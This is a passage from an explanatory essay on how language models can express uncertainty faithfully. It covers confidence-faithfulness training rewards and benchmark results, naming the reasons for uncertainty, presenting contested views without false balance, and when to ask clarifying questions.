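5. For replies with above-average faithfulness, the software multiplies the part of the training signal that rewards faithfulness by $1 + Z$.

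Suppose two replies both have faithfulness $F = 0.9$. If the model predicts 0.9 for one and 0.4 for the other, the multipliers are 2 and 1.75, so training reinforces the first more strongly. Replies with below-average faithfulness get no such bonus, even when the model predicts their faithfulness accurately.

A second model then converts the scores into ordinary phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". Developers can change the style of these phrases without repeating the compute-intensive training. Human judges preferred the results to those of an earlier fine-tuning method in 95% to 98% of comparisons of variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability.

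Liu and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 questions and tested it on ten datasets. They used a refined version of the faithfulness score described above, and they gave the two commercial models special instructions to help them express uncertainty:

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
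| Llama 3.1 8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% |

The trained Qwen model expressed its confidence more faithfully than GPT-5 but answered fewer questions correctly. Its stated confidence followed its internal confidence at every level, so its faithfulness score didn't come from always sounding moderately unsure.

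The faithfulness reward doesn't need a known answer, because it is calculated from the model's own replies. It also avoids a problem that Yona and colleagues describe, which is that a fixed training example that teaches a model to write "I don't know" becomes wrong if the model later learns the fact. Repeated sampling avoids this by measuring what the current model knows. But the full method also rewards correctness and agreement between confidence and accuracy, both of which require known answers.

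A developer could drop those two rewards and train on contested questions, but the model's answers would be strange. If half of its replies call rent control fair and half call it unfair, the faithful wording is "I'm about 50% sure that rent control is fair", which sounds as though more research would reveal the answer. If earlier training had raised the share of "unfair" replies to 88%, the faithful wording would be "Rent control is probably unfair", which presents the model's tendency to give that reply as a finding about rent control.

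### Naming the source of the uncertainty

Yona and colleagues accept that a single confidence score isn't enough, because a reader needs to know why the model is unsure. A person who reads "I'm 60% sure" can't tell whether to look up a newer page, supply a missing detail or think about their own priorities.

Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, argue that percentages are the wrong form for some kinds of uncertainty. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty from hermeneutic uncertainty, which arises because people can legitimately interpret the same situation in several ways. Hermeneutic uncertainty includes ethical uncertainty, which exists because human values are still developing. A doctor can reasonably say that an infection has a 70% chance of being bacterial. But if a patient keeps coming back with vague and changing complaints, the doctor may also wonder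 about abuse at home, whether to ask directly and what to write in the record. A probability for each possible illness wouldn't answer those questions, and a screen full of them could distract the doctor from the patient's situation.

For such cases, Delacroix and colleagues suggest that software should prompt professionals to look further, for instance by recommending that they give the patient more time to talk. For a teacher using software to review a student's essay on religious themes, they propose a "contestability indicator" that marks which comments concern a disputed interpretation and which concern technical errors. They want doctors, teachers and others affected to decide together how to word such warnings.

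Their argument about what a percentage leaves out is persuasive, but it rests on examples, not a trial. A vague invitation to consider family circumstances could also appear so often that doctors stop reading it. Hospitals could compare the two designs by measuring how often doctors notice planted warning signs.

In everyday answers, a few words are often enough to give the reason:

| Reason for uncertainty | Possible wording | What the reader can do |
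|---|---|---|
| The answer may be out of date | "When my training data ended, the finance minister was X. Someone else may have taken over since." | Check a recent source |
| Experts disagree | "Economists disagree about how much this law would reduce the supply of housing." | Compare the evidence on each side |
| The answer depends on values | "If tenants' security matters most to you, this counts in favor of the law. If owners' freedom matters more, it counts against." | Decide what matters more |
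| The answer depends on place | "You have 35 days left if you write dates as people do in England, or 64 if you use the American order." | Choose the version that applies |
| Nobody may have written it down | "I don't know how your ward arranges cover. Many hospitals start with their own pool of temporary staff." | Ask a colleague |

The first and last examples separate the information the model has from the information it lacks. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, illustrates the alternatives with a question about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but not about how they ended. It could invent a 15% cut in tariffs, decline to answer, or express uncertainty about everything. The reply that best fits its information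 describes the talks and adds that the model doesn't have the outcome.

Choosing the right wording is hard because a model often can't tell why an answer is uncertain. Giving the wrong reason for the uncertainty can mislead as much as a wrong answer. For example, if the rule on notice periods has changed, telling a tenant that "experts disagree about the notice period" would wrongly suggest that the law is unclear.

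A model may also learn to give warnings without learning when they apply. Yona and colleagues worry that it could hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of what it knows about that name. It could likewise add "this may have changed" to every answer. A tester could check for this by mixing questions about the finance minister with questions about the chemical symbol for gold and seeing whether the warning appears only in answers about the minister.

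### Presenting several views

An accurate reply to a contested question has to describe the disagreement. *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 2,941 debatable questions, each with several human-annotated partial answers that reflect different perspectives. It measures whether a reply acknowledges that the question is debatable (Dispute Awareness) and how fully it covers the perspectives (Perspective Diversity). The 12 models tested generally recognized debatable questions but differed widely in how well they covered the perspectives.

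That difference matters because a model can easily add "people disagree about rent control" to a one-sided reply. But neither score, as defined, measures whether the reply gives each view the weight it deserves. A reply could mention every perspective and still exaggerate how many economists hold one of them.

If a chatbot searches before answering, the range of views in its answer also depends on what the search returns. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) tests this step with questions from the debate website Kialo and from opinion surveys. For each survey question, GPT-4 wrote one supporting and one opposing perspective. Having only two perspectives makes scoring manageable, but somebody who supports rent control only during a housing emergency fits neither. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) combines Kialo's structured argument trees with Reddit's looser language to add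 variety.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) suggests that hearing two sides can help people judge disputed claims. Participants judged factual claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI systems or a consultation with one. The debate improved both their accuracy and their calibration, even when they had strong prior beliefs. Because these claims had answers that researchers could check, the experiment doesn't show whether opposing arguments also help people weigh values.

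### The risk of false balance

The main objection to such replies is that they can make a settled matter look open. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favors one. It quotes a writer who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but thinks it is fine for others to keep questioning this. It says false balance arises when people apply the good principle of letting audiences hear both sides to facts as well as opinions. It also cites research showing that a false claim can sway an audience even when a fact-check accompanies it, so mentioning a discredited view "for completeness" can mislead readers.

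A model can meet this objection by weighting views by evidence where evidence can decide between them. The reply to "Do vaccines cause autism?" should be a plain no, perhaps with an explanation of where the belief came from. If 55% of surveyed economists expect a rent law to reduce the supply of housing, the reply should report that split and the main findings behind it. Evidence can't settle whether tenants' security matters more than owners' freedom, so on that question the reply should explain what follows from each priority. For a question of taste, such as whether coriander tastes good, the reply doesn't need to survey opinion.

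*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) puts part of this rule into an instruction for models that answer from retrieved documents. The instruction tells the model that the documents may favor one side, so it should compare the strongest evidence for each side and not accept a conclusion just because a document is longer or more forceful. The model should report disagreement only if the question is "genuinely contested". This requires no extra model call, but the model must identify which questions are contested, and models often get this wrong.

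Some evidence suggests that false balance on settled science is uncommon. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how three models responded to users who doubted settled science. Scores for false balance stayed close to the minimum, and no model moved toward it under pressure. Llama asserted the scientific consensus about three times as strongly, while Mistral hardly changed. Three models are a small sample, and the test covered only settled questions. A model that responded to doubt on a contested question by asserting a consensus would overstate how much experts agree.

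### When to ask a question

For an underspecified question, the most direct remedy is to ask for the missing detail. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess about the user's meaning is right, $L$ the cost to the user of acting on a wrong guess, and $c$ the cost of an extra turn in the conversation. If the user can supply the detail and the model can then answer correctly, asking is better than guessing when

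$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

In the tenant's question about giving notice by 05/04, the model gave the American reading a 70% chance. If missing the deadline costs a month's rent of £1,000, guessing has an expected cost of £300. The model should ask which date is meant, since the tenant can answer in a few seconds. If a user wants a pancake recipe and hasn't said whether to use grams or cups, a wrong guess does almost no harm, so the model should just answer.

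Only details that change the answer are worth asking about. A model can check this by working out the answer under each plausible reading. If a notice period is three months in every region, the tenant's region doesn't matter. If the answers differ, the model can sometimes give both without asking the user first, as in the example of 35 or 64 days. Listing every answer soon becomes unwieldy, since three missing details with two possibilities each can produce eight answers.

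Each question also gives the user another chance to give up. If one user in ten leaves at each question, a model that asks three in a row loses 27% of its users before answering. An agent working overnight may have nobody to ask. It can then assume the safer reading and state that assumption, as in "I assumed that 05/04 means 5 April".

Ordinary training does little to encourage models to ask for missing details. Under right-or-wrong grading, a question scores nothing, while a guess at the tenant's date is right 70% of the time. A developer can change this by scoring the whole conversation. The training software gives a missing detail, such as the country, to a second model that plays the user. If the first model asks for the detail, the simulated user replies, and the software grades the final answer and subtracts a small penalty for the extra turn. With a penalty of 0.1 points, asking about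 the date scores 0.9 on average and guessing scores 0.7. On a clear question, answering at once scores 1 and asking scores 0.9, so this scoring also discourages needless questions.

This design still needs a correct answer for each version of the missing detail, so it suits dates, places and units better than values. It also depends on how realistic the simulated user is, since a real tenant may not know which region's rules apply, or may answer a different question from the one the model asked. The reward can reinforce asking only if the model sometimes asks during training, which is unlikely if its responses all assume the same reading.

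Instructions are an easier option, and a prompt describing when to abstain helped in *AbstentionBench*. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* by Liu and colleagues links better self-monitoring to recognizing when a conversation needs clarification. But a model must detect that a detail is missing before it can request it, and high confidence in the default reading makes detection less likely.

When a user asks a question about values, a model can often give a more useful reply by first asking "Which matters more to you?", but it may then agree with whatever the user answers. A better reply explains what the user's priority implies and still mentions the strongest argument against it.

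### How users respond to hedged answers

Developers may hesitate to add these behaviors because users seem to like decisive answers. Karpowicz suggests that a partial answer can irritate people who would have been satisfied by an invented one. Yona and colleagues discuss the objection that constant hedging looks incompetent, and reply that a warning can cover only part of an answer. For example, a chatbot can mark just one doubtful date or line of code. This would reduce the annoyance, but it doesn't show that users would prefer the marked answer to one that sounds confident throughout.

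The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that users perceive a model as more accurate when its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and its wording conveys that confidence faithfully. This is encouraging for developers, because their models could express uncertainty without seeming less accurate. But users can perceive a model as accurate without making better decisions, and they might also trust a model that faithfully expresses high confidence when it names the former minister instead of the current one.

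The human ratings of rewritten hedges are similarly limited because they show that judges found the phrases natural and helpful, but not whether a reader would act differently after seeing "probably". The COVID-19 debate study comes closer, since it measured whether people judged the claims correctly. However, its participants were English speakers in the United States who were asked to read the arguments in a controlled exercise, while someone with a quick question about rent may not read the second side's argument.

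A more direct experiment would give people the same outdated answer about a notice period with no warning, with "I'm 70% sure", or with "this rule may have changed since my training data ended". Researchers could then count how many people checked the current rule before acting. Repeating the test with answers that were still correct would show how much unnecessary checking each warning caused.
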